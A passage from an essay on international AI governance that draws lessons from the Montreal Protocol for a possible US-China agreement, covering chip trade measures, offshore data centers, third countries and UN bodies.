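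Members soon went much further. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved their deadline forward to 1996. Members also kept adding chemicals to the treaty, and in 2016 they added a group of greenhouse gases that barely affect ozone. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the original treaty. Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes most developing and most industrial members, and the change binds those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes longer, because each country has to ratify the amendment.

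Trade measures gave outsiders a reason to join. Members could not import the listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later could not export to them either. In the example with ten countries, joining without trade measures always leaves a country 3 worse off, because it gives up 5 and gains 2 from its own action. It would join if staying out meant losing more than 3 in trade. Each new member also shrinks the market left to outsiders, so the pressure to join grows with membership.

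Developing countries complained instead that richer countries had caused most of the damage, and that replacing the chemicals would be expensive for countries that were just beginning to buy refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten more years to make the cuts, but China and India stayed out. In 1990 members created a fund to pay for the switch. They planned to spend $160 million over three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did by 1992.

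Governments can copy some of this for AI. Chips are an obvious subject for trade measures because few companies make the best ones. But a penalty for staying out works only if joining ends it. The United States already denies China its most advanced chips on national security grounds, whatever China does about AI safety. To use chips as an inducement, it would have to sell China better ones if China accepted limits. KJZZ reports that Trump said after Shenzhen that he wanted China to get only older chips and would be fine with it getting none. Selling better chips would also increase China's ability to build the systems the agreement was supposed to limit. The Montreal fund didn't have this conflict because it paid for replacements for CFCs.

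The biggest difference is probably that CFCs could be replaced. Chemical companies could sell other coolants, and some expected to profit from them. If dangerous AI capabilities can't be separated from useful ones, a company that gives them up has nothing equally valuable to sell. Cutting CFCs also cost little enough that the U.S. government expected the country to gain even if it acted alone, whereas acting alone is the worst choice in Carlsmith's example.

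The Montreal Protocol's history is a reason not to reject a small agreement just because it wouldn't solve the whole problem. Its 1987 limits were too weak to protect the ozone layer, but they became strong enough because members had agreed in advance to review the science regularly and had a quick way to act on it. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests also started narrow, but it left underground testing to later negotiations that took decades.

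### Why other countries matter

Even an agreement between just the United States and China would depend on several other countries. To track new chips from the factory, inspectors would need cooperation from Taiwan and the Netherlands, where one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

Other countries could also become havens for developers avoiding limits at home. Before the American rules of November, the Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from data centers rented abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. A developer could likewise rent data centers abroad to train a model forbidden at home. Governments could apply their limits to their companies' work abroad, but that would not stop a local start-up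 or a foreign subsidiary that had cut ties with its parent company. Countries that host large data centers would at least have to report who was using them.

Some of these countries may later have leading developers of their own. That prospect affects the bargain between the two large powers from the start, because each would be giving up its chance to come first. Suppose both hold back, but a third country might reach superintelligence first, with the same 60% risk of extinction and the same value of 0.4 for the order that follows. Restraint is then worth 0.63 if no outsider does so and 0.16 if one does. It is better than rushing only while the chance of an outsider getting there first is below about 28%. If that chance rises over time, a deal that was sensible in its first year could fail later even if neither member cheats.

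Countries without large developers have a different claim to be included, because a pandemic or an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill their people too, and they have no say in decisions made in Washington or Beijing. Global Times reports that Trump portrayed the United States and China as the only leading players. That may be roughly true of building the technology, but other countries share its risks. The Brussels Times complains that Europe is left out of the discussions, although its AI Act already regulates the most capable models.

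The United States and China could consult other governments, publish inspection results and let others report suspected violations without giving every government a veto, which has worked poorly in the talks on autonomous weapons. They could also leave the agreement open to new members on published terms, as the Montreal Protocol's founders did.

Many governments want access to AI more than limits on it. Xi has warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and has offered to help developing countries build their own AI, according to The Daily Jagran. To support this offer, China helped found the World AI Cooperation Organization on July 29, 2026, an intergovernmental body centered on open-source models and developing countries. According to The Brussels Times, China also has a commercial motive, because the organization could spread Chinese models while American companies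 slow down.

A generous offer of AI could bring many countries into a safety agreement, much as the Montreal fund did. But once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can withdraw it or monitor what they do with it, so sharing the most capable models this way would create the future developers that a narrow agreement has to guard against. Countries could instead get low-cost access to models that run in supervised data centers, or open models that are useful for medicine and farming but well below the dangerous level. China may be moving in this direction. Its officials have discussed with industry whether to restrict overseas access to the most advanced models, according to *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, an opinion article in The Indian Express by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research center.

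Reddy doesn't expect the United States and China to limit AI capabilities. He thinks it's more feasible for them to warn each other of incidents, develop common tests and require people to identify themselves before using powerful hacking models. Governments outside the talks could adopt all three measures without anyone's permission. Common tests would be especially useful, because countries that can't agree on an acceptable level of risk could still measure the same things.

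The United Nations has the broadest membership but the least power over developers. In August 2025, its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report each year on AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue in which all governments can discuss the findings. Neither can impose limits, and both deal only with civilian AI. The panel could still help persuade a government that doesn't believe in the danger, as in Carlsmith's example, because officials may trust the panel's reports more than warnings from a rival country's companies.

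The Trump administration opposes anything stronger. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan). The administration has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which the leaders of several countries left out of their talks will also attend.
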